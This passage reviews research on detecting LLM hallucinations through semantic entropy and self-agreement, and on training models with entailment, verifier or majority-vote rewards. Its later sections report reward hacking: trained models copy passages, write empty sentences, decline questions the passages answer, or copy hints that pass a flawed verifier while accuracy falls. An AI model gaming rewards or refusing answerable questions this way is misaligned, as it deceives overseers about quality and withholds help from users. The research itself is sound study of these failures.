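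$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability that an answer falls in group $c$. The standard version estimates $p_c$ from the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. A "discrete" version uses the share of sampled answers in each group, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it works about as well. The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and highest if they all mean different things.

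In both studies, the NLI model's premise is the question joined to one answer, and its hypothesis is the question joined to the other. This turns a one-word answer such as "Paris" into a statement, so that it and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 instead of an NLI model to judge entailment, with a prompt that states the question once and then gives both answers. The question here only helps to settle what each answer means, unlike a question used alone as the premise.

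Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping step by hand on 300 generated answers. The step was correct for 92.7% of answers on the quiz dataset TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage.

Requiring entailment in both directions can separate answers that most people would accept as the same. A Llama 2 model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but not the other way around, so the program put the answers in two groups and wrongly treated the model as unsure.

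Both studies report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With the open model OPT-30B, Kuhn and colleagues measured 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues found that entropy based on meaning averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of dataset and model. The averages were 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states.

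Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies can differ just because they cover different events. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer and answered each question three more times. The average entropy over the six questions separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

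### Eight answers for Sydney, two for Canberra

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, saying Sydney eight times and Canberra twice. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50$$

The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. Ten answers can have an entropy of at most $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats, so 0.50 is fairly low. Here are some other ways the ten answers might divide:

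| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Is the favoured answer true? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Canberra | 0 | Yes |
| 8 Canberra, 2 Sydney | 0.50 | Yes |
| 4 Sydney, 3 Canberra, 2 Melbourne, 1 Perth | 1.28 | No |
| 8 Sydney, 2 Canberra | 0.50 | No |
| 10 Sydney | 0 | No |

The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so swapping the two cities' names does not change the result. A model that always answers Sydney gets the best possible score, as does one that always answers Canberra.

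SelfCheckGPT does worse on this example because it scores a particular answer rather than the spread of answers. With an ideal NLI model and the same ten samples, a main answer of "Sydney" would get a contradiction score of 0.2 and "Canberra" would get 0.8. SelfCheckGPT would therefore mark "Canberra", the true answer, as the likely error.

### What the method's developers claim

Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right form of a protein and sometimes a similar wrong one. They exclude errors learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies told in pursuit of a reward. They write that the method "does not guarantee factuality".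 Farquhar said in a University of Oxford news release (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Some later descriptions are less careful. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of error-detection methods, describes low semantic entropy as "suggesting factual grounding". It divides the entropy by the maximum to get a hallucination score. This score is 0.22 out of 1 for the model that favours Sydney and 0 for the model that always says Sydney.

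The term "confabulation" can also mislead, because papers define it differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for an error that recurs however the question is worded, which is nearly the opposite of Farquhar and colleagues' usage. The paper uses "semantic illusions" for errors that disappear under a different wording. The distinction is useful because some errors that persist across repeated samples from one prompt might be detected if the evaluator rephrases the question.

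### Errors that a model repeats

These limits matter more the more often a model repeats the same error across its answers. Farquhar and colleagues argued that arbitrary errors were a main category, because semantic entropy outperformed methods that can also detect other kinds. But their main tests used Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, and the mix of errors seems to change as models improve.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and the science questions in SciQ. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger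 share of the larger models' errors.

They then tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC values across the four models and two datasets.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
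| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy is partly built into the test, because the researchers selected these errors for their lack of variation. Its values can fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary, which gives them higher entropy than the repeated errors. The other detectors don't measure agreement between samples, so their lower scores are more informative and suggest that repeated errors also resemble correct answers in other ways. The two trained classifiers do best, but they learned from answers labeled right or wrong, and those labels supplied outside facts.

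In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) tested newer models with five samples per question. The table gives the AUROC of the best of six agreement measures for each model and dataset. Choosing the best measure after seeing the results slightly inflates these figures.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
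| PopQA, questions on famous and obscure subjects | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| SelfAware, questions with no known answer | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On TriviaQA, agreement was much less useful for the two stronger models, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding. The pattern was reversed on PopQA, possibly because strong models still guess about obscure subjects and their guesses vary. Capability alone therefore doesn't determine how useful agreement is. On the unanswerable questions, agreement was useless for GPT-4o and Gemini because they tended to invent an answer and then repeat it.

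The kind of question also matters for weaker models. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 16 older open models and varied the prompt, for example by shuffling the options. One question asks how to treat a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B changed its answer with the order of the options, while the version trained to follow instructions always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. Comparing answers would warn about the first model but not the second, which is more dangerous for someone who trusts consistency.

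Most errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, stayed the same across prompts. Errors on the medical benchmark Med-HALT were much more random. Llama 2 13B Chat changed its answer to about 60% of the Med-HALT questions depending on the prompt, although its overall accuracy stayed close to 35%.

Ganesh and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that detectors measure consistency instead of correctness. Across four detectors and three benchmarks, average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 tests, and between right and wrong answers in 6 of 12. The detector based on SelfCheckGPT distinguished right from wrong answers on two benchmarks but fell short of significance on TruthfulQA, where one would expect agreement to be least informative.

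Another kind of self-agreement has a similar problem. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more physician-confirmed clinical mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark performance. This is a correlation across only ten models, and the study didn't measure agreement among repeated answers, but the result counts against using a model's approval of its own work as a sign of reliability.

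Low variation among a model's answers may not even reflect confidence. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that models trained to follow instructions may give similar answers even when they are uncertain, which makes the entropy misleadingly low. Training that directly rewards agreement could make this worse, which a later section examines.

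### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement points to truth when correct answers coincide and errors scatter. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are spread evenly over $m$ wrong answers. If two independent samples agree, the chance that they are right is

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2 / m}$$

With $p = 0.4$ and ten equally likely wrong answers, the chance that two matching answers are right is 0.82, even though the model is wrong more often than right. With only one possible wrong answer, as in a yes/no question, the chance falls to 0.31. The model that says Sydney 80% of the time and Canberra 20% also has only one wrong answer, so $p = 0.2$ and $m = 1$, and two matching answers from it have only a 6% chance of being right.

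Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of which answer the model favours, but it doesn't show whether that answer is true. If the model wrongly favours Sydney as the capital of Australia, a thousand samples will show that preference more clearly than ten.

Kuhn and colleagues found that OPT-30B's answers to trivia questions varied more in meaning when the model was wrong. Ten answers to a question had an average of 1.89 different meanings when it was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. On CoQA, the averages were much closer, at 1.27 and 1.77.

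An evaluator usually can't know $p$ for a particular question, but can estimate how often unanimous answers are right across many questions whose answers are known. The following figures are invented, but they follow the pattern Tan and colleagues found, in which variable errors became rarer while repeated errors stayed constant.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
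| Right, all samples agree | 600 | 850 |
| Right, samples vary | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong, all samples agree | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong, samples vary | 300 | 50 |
| Share of unanimous answers that are right | 92% | 94% |
| Share of errors that are unanimous | 14% | 50% |

A unanimous answer from the stronger model is slightly more likely to be true than one from the weaker model. But checking for disagreement would expose only half of the stronger model's errors, compared with 86% of the weaker model's. Agreement may therefore be quite useful for deciding whether to trust a typical answer, but it becomes less useful for finding the remaining errors as the model improves.

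The 94% would also not carry over to a different set of questions. If the questions concern popular myths, the model may repeat the same error far more often, which would make unanimous answers weaker evidence of truth.

Agreement between different models is often better evidence, since they are less likely to share a mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. The two models come from different developers, which probably helps. But different models can still learn the same misconception from the same web pages, and Chauhan warns that a second model used as a judge will miss such shared errors.

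## What happens when a model is trained to raise an entailment score?

The score usually rises, and sometimes the text improves too. Some models trained this way have written summaries that human readers found better supported. Others have learned to copy their sources, decline to answer questions, or write sentences so vague that they can't be wrong.

### Why a good measure can be a bad reward

When a scorer is used only to evaluate a model, a few overrated outputs hardly change the average score. Training the model to raise that score favors whatever scores highest, including outputs that the scorer gets wrong. If an empty phrase inflates the score, for example, the model may learn to write it every time, even if it rarely did before training.

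Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the original model writes answer $y$, $R(y)$ the answer's reward, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. As Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) note in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty is a model that writes each answer with probability

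$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y) \, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that 2% of a model's answers are unsupported but get a perfect score of 1, and that the other 98% correctly get 0.8. The average is 0.804, so an evaluator would hardly notice the mistakes. With GRPO's default $\beta$ of 0.04, a lead of 0.2 multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{0.2/0.04}$, or about 148. The overrated answers would grow from 2% to 75%, and the average score would rise to 0.95. Real training may stop well before that point, but it pushes the model in that direction.

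### An early success with summaries

An influential early test of entailment as a reward came from Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023). In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, they trained Google's T5 models to summarise BBC news articles in one sentence. The article was the premise and the summary was the hypothesis. A finished summary received the reward

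$$(1-\alpha)\log P_E + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_0(\text{summary})}{\pi(\text{summary})}$$

where $P_E$ is the entailment score, $\pi_0$ is the original summariser and $\pi$ is the one in training. The second term is negative when the new model finds a summary more probable than the original did, so it discourages drift. The researchers tried a light penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) and a heavier one ($\alpha = 0.2$), and also varied how randomly the model picked its words. The human ratings below cover 100 summaries per model, with three raters each.

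| Largest model (11 billion parameters) | Before | Light penalty | Heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the NLI model | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Fully supported, according to people | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Covers the important points, according to people | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 61.0% | 45.3% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
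| Tokens that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |

With the light penalty, the NLI figure rose by 31 points and the human figure for support rose by 29, so most of the improvement was real. The NLI model was far more lenient than the raters, who were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation, but it had been about as lenient before training. Using the NLI model as a reward also worked better than using it to filter the training data, which raised the human figure only to 31.3%.

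The summaries became shorter, and their vocabulary moved closer to the article's, but the model didn't copy long passages. Part of the gain came from omitting details or making them less specific. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose NLI classification changed during training, nearly always for the better. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. Readers of one-sentence summaries may well prefer this, and the ratings suggest they did.

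The reward could not detect most of the remaining errors. A majority of raters found 39 of the 100 summaries from the lightly penalised model unsupported, and 28 of those contained a small addition such as a name, number, place or job title. The NLI model had classed most of these additions as entailed. One summary gave a man's job, which the article never mentioned. Roit and colleagues suspect that the NLI model was relying on its own knowledge, which would be another case of attestation bias. A reward with that bias does not discourage a summariser from adding claims that the NLI model already treats as true.

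The smallest summariser, with 220 million parameters, raised its entailment rate, but its summaries shrank to half the length of the journalists' summaries, despite the heavier penalty. Versions with 770 million and 11 billion parameters kept roughly their original length. Roit and colleagues suggest that larger models can satisfy both parts of the reward, and that a larger original model may give a more useful penalty because it assigns low probability to bad summaries. All these models are now old, and larger models have since learned shortcuts too.

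### Explanations that entail the right option

Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *RLearner-LLM*, applied the idea to explanations of multiple-choice questions in biology, medicine and law. The questions came from PeerWise, a platform where students write questions and explanations for one another. Training had four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on 13,211 explanations by students.
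2. The model wrote several explanations for each of 500 questions.
3. An NLI model scored each explanation, with the explanation as the premise and the text of the correct option as the hypothesis. A second model, the verifier, rated its quality from 1 to 5.
4. A program combined the two scores, made preference pairs from explanations whose combined scores differed by at least 0.05, and trained the model on them with DPO.

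The simpler version of the combined score is the average of the entailment score and the verifier's rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Another version multiplies the two, subtracts a small penalty for length, and gives no reward to explanations that cover too little of the correct option's text.

Bao and colleagues tested three models on five sets of questions, and the average entailment score rose in 11 of the 15 combinations. LLaMA-2-13B's score rose on all five sets, including from 0.056 to 0.321 on Cardiff Biology. Qwen3-8B's score fell on three sets and Gemma 4 E4B's fell on one.

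Bao and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that an explanation lacks a chain of reasoning leading to the answer, and a higher score as a sign of better logical grounding. But an explanation can entail the correct option simply by stating it. In their showcased example, the correct option, C, says that ATP, the molecule that powers muscles, "is generated anaerobically through substrate level phosphorylation using creatine phosphate". The trained model's explanation repeats this almost word for word as the reason C is correct, and scores 0.943. The fine-tuned model's explanation, which discusses why other options are wrong, scores 0.001.

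A perfect NLI model would give the repetition a high score too. The sentence states the right answer, which a student would want, but gives no reason for it. The prompts also appear to include the correct option, so repeating it doesn't show that the model could have answered correctly without being given it.

The comparisons with other training signals make the logical interpretation harder to defend. These are the results on Cardiff Biology:

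| Model and training | Average entailment score | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, fine-tuned only | 0.056 | 19.9 |
| Then DPO on the verifier's rating, 165 pairs | 0.297 | 6.6 |
| Then DPO on the verifier's rating, 458 pairs | 0.291 | 5.8 |
| Then DPO on both scores, averaged | 0.321 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned only | 0.196 | – |
| Then DPO on the verifier's rating | 0.137 | – |
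| Then DPO on the entailment score | 0.142 | – |
| Then DPO on both scores, averaged | 0.139 to 0.141 | – |
| Then DPO on both scores, multiplied | 0.182 to 0.186 | – |

With LLaMA-2, training without an entailment score achieved about nine-tenths of the increase. Generation time fell by more than two-thirds in every trained version, which suggests that the explanations became much shorter. Of the fine-tuned model's Cardiff explanations, 69% contained web addresses that the researchers count as invented, and 46% repeated a six-word phrase. The NLI model reads at most 512 tokens, so some long explanations may have lost their conclusions before scoring. Removing clutter could therefore explain much of the rise without any change in reasoning. The entailment signal may have contributed more on Sydney Biology, where the score was 0.054 after fine-tuning, 0.277 after training on the verifier's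 rating, and 0.356 after training on both the rating and the entailment score.

Training Qwen on the entailment score alone lowered that score, and no combination of scores brought it back to its starting level. Bao and colleagues write that both ways of combining the scores beat either score alone, but in their table the averaged version does no better than entailment alone. They also expected entailment-only training to produce short snippets that score well with the NLI model. The drop in the entailment score doesn't fit that expectation, although such snippets could still have appeared.

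They acknowledge a risk of circularity, because the same small NLI model scores both the training pairs and the test results. They offer three replies: the reward also includes the verifier's rating, one version requires coverage of the correct option, and GPT-4o-mini compared some of the explanations as an outside judge. They add that a larger NLI model with no role in training would be a useful check.

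The first two replies are weak for the main LLaMA-2 result. The verifier is a separate signal, but the other half of the reward can still favour explanations that this particular NLI model overrates. The coverage requirement did not apply, because the LLaMA-2 runs used the averaged version. It would not have prevented restatement anyway, since restating the option easily covers its text.

The third reply is better, but the judge's preferences don't follow the entailment scores. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained Qwen model to the fine-tuned one in 95 of 100 comparisons, although Qwen's entailment score had fallen on three of the five sets. In 69 of 100 LLaMA-2 comparisons, it preferred the fine-tuned model to a version whose entailment score was five times as high. It also preferred its own explanations to the trained Qwen model's in 95 of 100. Bao and colleagues attribute the trained models'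 losses in these last two tests to such judges' known tendency to favour long answers. That may be right, but the same bias would also make the judge's preferences weak evidence when they support Bao and colleagues.

They also repeated the experiment without questions whose official answer differed from the one most students chose. Entailment scores rose in four of six cases and fell in both Qwen cases. Excluding those questions makes it more likely that the hypotheses were true, but none of the study's measures separately checks whether the explanations are true. An explanation that gives a false reason and then states the correct option can get full marks.

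Using one NLI model for both optimisation and testing causes the same problem even without training. In *Self-Correcting RAG*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use an NLI model to guide a search through possible answers, with a severe penalty for contradicting the retrieved evidence. They then use the same type of model, RoBERTa-large-mnli, to measure how often the answers contradict their evidence. One would expect such a search to produce a low contradiction rate even if the NLI model were often wrong. The exact-match results are stronger evidence because the NLI model plays no part in scoring them. On average, the method matched the reference answers exactly 37.1% of the time, the highest rate among the systems they tested.

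### Copied and empty sentences

Many assistants answer questions from passages that a search engine retrieves. A natural reward for such a system is the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. Pham and colleagues trained models on this reward, using Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B to check whether the passages supported each sentence.

They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words fall within strings of five or more words that appear exactly in the passages. All other sentences count as the model's own. They call one of these empty if the checker finds it supported by the question alone, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. Using the question as the premise is useful here because the aim is to find sentences that only repeat what the question assumes.

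Copying raises the reward because the checker nearly always accepts copied text. Let $s_c$ be the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, $s_a$ the share of the model's own sentences that it accepts, and $\rho$ the share of sentences that are copied. The reward is then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

On ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, the checker accepted 95.8% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B copied and 84.7% of those it wrote itself. A model could therefore raise its reward from 0.847 to 0.958 by copying everything, without improving its own sentences. Bias alone does not explain this gap, because people also found fewer errors in copied sentences. When they labelled about 131,000 sentences from another set of answers, they found errors in 1.9% of the copied ones and 12.2% of the others.

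The table shows Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA before and after training. The copying column counts words, not sentences, and the empty-sentence column gives the share of the model's supported sentences that are empty. The last column gives the share of ASQA's expected short answers that appear in the model's answers.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Questions declined | Expected answers found |
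|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the answers shrank to 14 words and contained far fewer of the expected facts. By the end of training, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut, and its reward reached 99.8% while the share of copied words fell from 45.5% to 4.6%. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released.", and it gave the expected answer only 0.5% of the time. An evaluator who checked only for copying would have thought this model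 had improved.

Each defence limited one shortcut but encouraged another. The drift penalty held copying at its original level, but the model declined more questions and wrote more empty sentences. The copying penalty reduced copying sharply, but the model then declined almost two-thirds of the questions. The checker must have counted most of these refusals as supported, since the average reward was still 92%. Some refusals were correct, because the passages didn't contain the answer. But across all the tests, 47% of the refusals from models trained with the copying penalty were for questions the passages answered at least in part.

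DPO also increased copying. Pham and colleagues tried to prevent this by training only on pairs whose two answers copied almost the same amount, but the share of copied words still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%.

One reason for these results is that GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same credit. An empty sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely, and a well-supported one in a low-scoring answer becomes less likely. Pham and colleagues calculated how GRPO would treat the sentences in answers by four untrained models:

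| Kind of sentence | More likely | Less likely | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 36.3% | 14.1% | 49.6% |
| Model's own, empty | 40.9% | 28.7% | 30.5% |
| Model's own, informative and supported | 50.1% | 16.3% | 33.6% |
| Model's own, unsupported | 19.7% | 75.7% | 4.6% |

The reward discourages unsupported sentences and slightly favours informative, supported sentences over copied or empty ones. GRPO makes 50.1% of the informative, supported sentences more likely, against 36.3% of the copied or empty ones. Pham and colleagues emphasise that the rates are almost equal, 75.5% and 72.0%, when they leave out the sentences that GRPO does not change. GRPO also makes copied or empty sentences more likely much more often than it makes them less likely.

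### Crediting only what the model writes itself

Pham and colleagues' solution, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives no credit to a sentence that is copied, empty or unsupported. For any other sentence, the credit depends on the probability $p$ that the checker gives to "supported":

$$\text{credit} = 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

This is 0 when $p$ is 0.5 and 1 when $p$ is 1. A sentence with $p = 0.6$ scores 0.26 and one with $p = 0.95$ scores 0.93, so training rewards the model for writing sentences the checker is confident about. GRPO then compares each sentence with every other sentence in the group of sampled answers, instead of comparing whole answers.

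The next table gives averages for Qwen3.5-9B over five question sets, three of which were not used in training. The "sentence reward" baseline also credits sentences one at a time, but it accepts copied and empty ones. A different language model, Gemma 4 31B, judged the errors, and a different checker counted the supported sentences.

| Training | Errors among the model's own sentences | Its own supported sentences per answer | Questions declined |
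|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 4.9% |
| GRPO with drift penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 11.8% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9% | 3.0 | 0.2% |

The copying penalty has the best result in the first column, but the model trained with it declined four out of five questions. Authored-Sentence Credit reduced errors in all 20 combinations of model and question set, by a median of 38%, and the median increase in supported sentences was 46%. On the other three models, the sentence reward had a slightly lower average error rate, but the models trained with it copied more and wrote fewer supported sentences of their own. The main advantage of Authored-Sentence Credit is therefore that it reduces errors without making the model write less.

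The absolute error rates are less certain than the comparisons. The judge counted a sentence as an error only if it gave "yes, supported" a probability below 3.5 in ten billion. The researchers chose this cut-off because it matched human labels best, and its balanced accuracy on other labelled sentences was 81%. Human annotators confirmed the improvement in one case, Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 250 questions, they checked one sentence from each version of the model, and found 33.2% unsupported before training and 24.8% after.

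The method works less well on questions that the passages don't answer. A refusal earns no credit if the checker finds it empty or unsupported, so the trained models attempted most of the questions that the original models had rightly declined. On those questions, the judge usually preferred the refusal. The copying test also misses close paraphrases, although the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the originals in 17 of the 20 combinations.

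The reward measures faithfulness to the passages, not truth, and better support did not make the answers noticeably more correct. On ASQA, the share of expected answers found stayed within one point of its original value for all four models.

### When the score rises and correctness falls

People could disagree about whether the text got better or worse in the studies so far. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a task where correctness is beyond dispute. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a program called the verifier accepts or rejects each answer.

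The model had to use a table of rules to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, then write out the resulting 12 digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint with the last two digits correct and at least one error in the first ten, so copying the hint always earned the reward for a wrong answer.

Moya and colleagues first trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers the verifier would reject. They then trained it for 20 rounds of GRPO with no drift penalty. On new questions, the share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five training runs and in runs from a different starting mixture.

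This setting is artificial because the researchers provided the hint and had already taught the model to copy it. It shows how badly a reward can mislead, not how often that happens in practice. But an entailment check can have a similar weakness, because comparing an answer with a reference can leave the answer's extra details unchecked.

Their theory describes when this happens. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. Writing a dot for the rate of change during training, correctness falls whenever

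$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

The left side is the loss from accepted answers shifting towards wrong ones, and the right side is the gain from more acceptances. At the start of the experiment, $p$ was 0.695 and $q$ was 0.562, so correctness would fall if $q$ rose by more than 0.63 points for each point that $p$ rose.

Whether $q$ rises depends on how the model's parameters link the different kinds of answer. Let $\bar{s}_G$, $\bar{s}_H$ and $\bar{s}_N$ be the directions in which the parameters have to move to make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. The share of accepted errors grows when

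$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if moving the model from rejected answers towards correct ones also moves it from correct answers towards accepted errors. It is negative if learning the task properly moves the model away from those errors. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so once accepted errors are common, training can make them more common.

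Whether training improves correctness therefore depends heavily on the starting share of errors. In simulations where 10% of accepted answers were wrong at first, acceptance and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. These percentages are specific to the simulations, but they suggest why an entailment reward might help one model and harm another. The theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, which is not true of any NLI model.

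A developer cannot tell from the training record which accepted answers are wrong, because the verifier gives correct answers and accepted errors the same reward. Moya and colleagues prove that no method limited to that record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers.

Checking whether some of the accepted answers were actually correct solved the problem in the experiment. After each round, a program checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted the training to make the errors less likely. Accuracy on the test questions reached 95.2%, with an average of only 72 checks per run. Checking every accepted answer raised it to 97.2%. These checks were error-free because the task had known answers, whereas an audit of factual claims would need people or reliable sources.

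### Combining several imperfect metrics

Some developers may have no such labels but have several automatic metrics with different weaknesses. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) argue for combining them in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. In their method, a language model writes two similarly worded summaries of a document. Two metrics then score them: the NLI-based SummaC-Conv, and SBERTScore, which measures how similar the summary's sentences are to the document's. The method keeps the pair only if both metrics prefer the same summary, and trains the model on the remaining pairs with DPO.

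Requiring the metrics to agree removes the need to weight their scores, which are on different scales. Using similar summaries also makes it less likely that a metric will score one higher for its style or length. Because both summaries come from the model's ordinary output, the metrics are never applied to the strange text that prolonged optimization for reward can produce.

Ye and colleagues report consistent gains in factual consistency on news articles and Reddit posts. Their models ranged from BART, with 406 million parameters, to GPT-J, LLaMA 3.2 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and the smaller models became about as consistent as the larger ones. They also say that training never collapsed, whereas it did for the smallest model in Roit and colleagues' study. They evaluated their models with other metrics, including AlignScore, and with comparisons by ChatGPT. That is better than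 testing on the training metrics, but AlignScore shares some of SummaC-Conv's weaknesses, such as giving high scores to empty phrases.

Agreement between the metrics helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose each metric gives the wrong summary the higher score in 30% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%. The program keeps the 58% of pairs on which they agree, and about 16% of the kept labels are wrong. If the metrics always make the same mistakes, the program keeps every pair and 30% of the labels are still wrong. Metrics that both give higher scores to wording close to the source would be closer to the second case.

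## Do models become more truthful when trained on their own consistency?

Models trained on their own consistency often become more truthful at first. Several small models made fewer factual errors after training on signals from their own answers, and models rewarded for matching their own majority answer got better at mathematics. Most of the gain comes from correcting errors that vary between samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, this training tends to make it give that answer more often. After enough of this training, some models gave the same answer to every question.

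### The self-alignment loop

Self-alignment for factual accuracy usually has five steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. A program scores the answers, using the model's own outputs or judgements.
3. The program makes preference pairs, each with a high-scoring answer and a low-scoring one.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs.
5. The trained model writes new answers, and the loop starts again.

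If a model gives Sydney as Australia's capital eight times out of ten, a score based on agreement ranks "Sydney" above "Canberra" at step 2. Step 3 turns that ranking into a training label that marks the correct answer as worse. After training on this label, the model starts the next round outputting "Sydney" even more often.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the effect for reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 to answers matching the most frequent answer and 0 to all others. Let $p$ be the share of the most frequent answer and $\beta$ the weight of the drift penalty. The best trade-off between reward and penalty changes that share to

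$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, chosen for illustration, Sydney's share grows from 80% to 92%, 97% and 99% over three rounds, while Canberra's falls from 20% to about 1%. Real training changes the shares less in each round. If the model had started with Canberra at 80%, Canberra's share would have grown in the same way, and the model would have improved.

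He and colleagues prove that repeated rounds converge on the initial majority answer if that answer stays in the majority and every round raises its share. *Co-RL* (2026) analyses training under a majority reward and finds that the right answer becomes more likely if its probability is above 50% and less likely if it is below. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this kind of training as a race between the leading answers, with a random outcome even when each training step is small.

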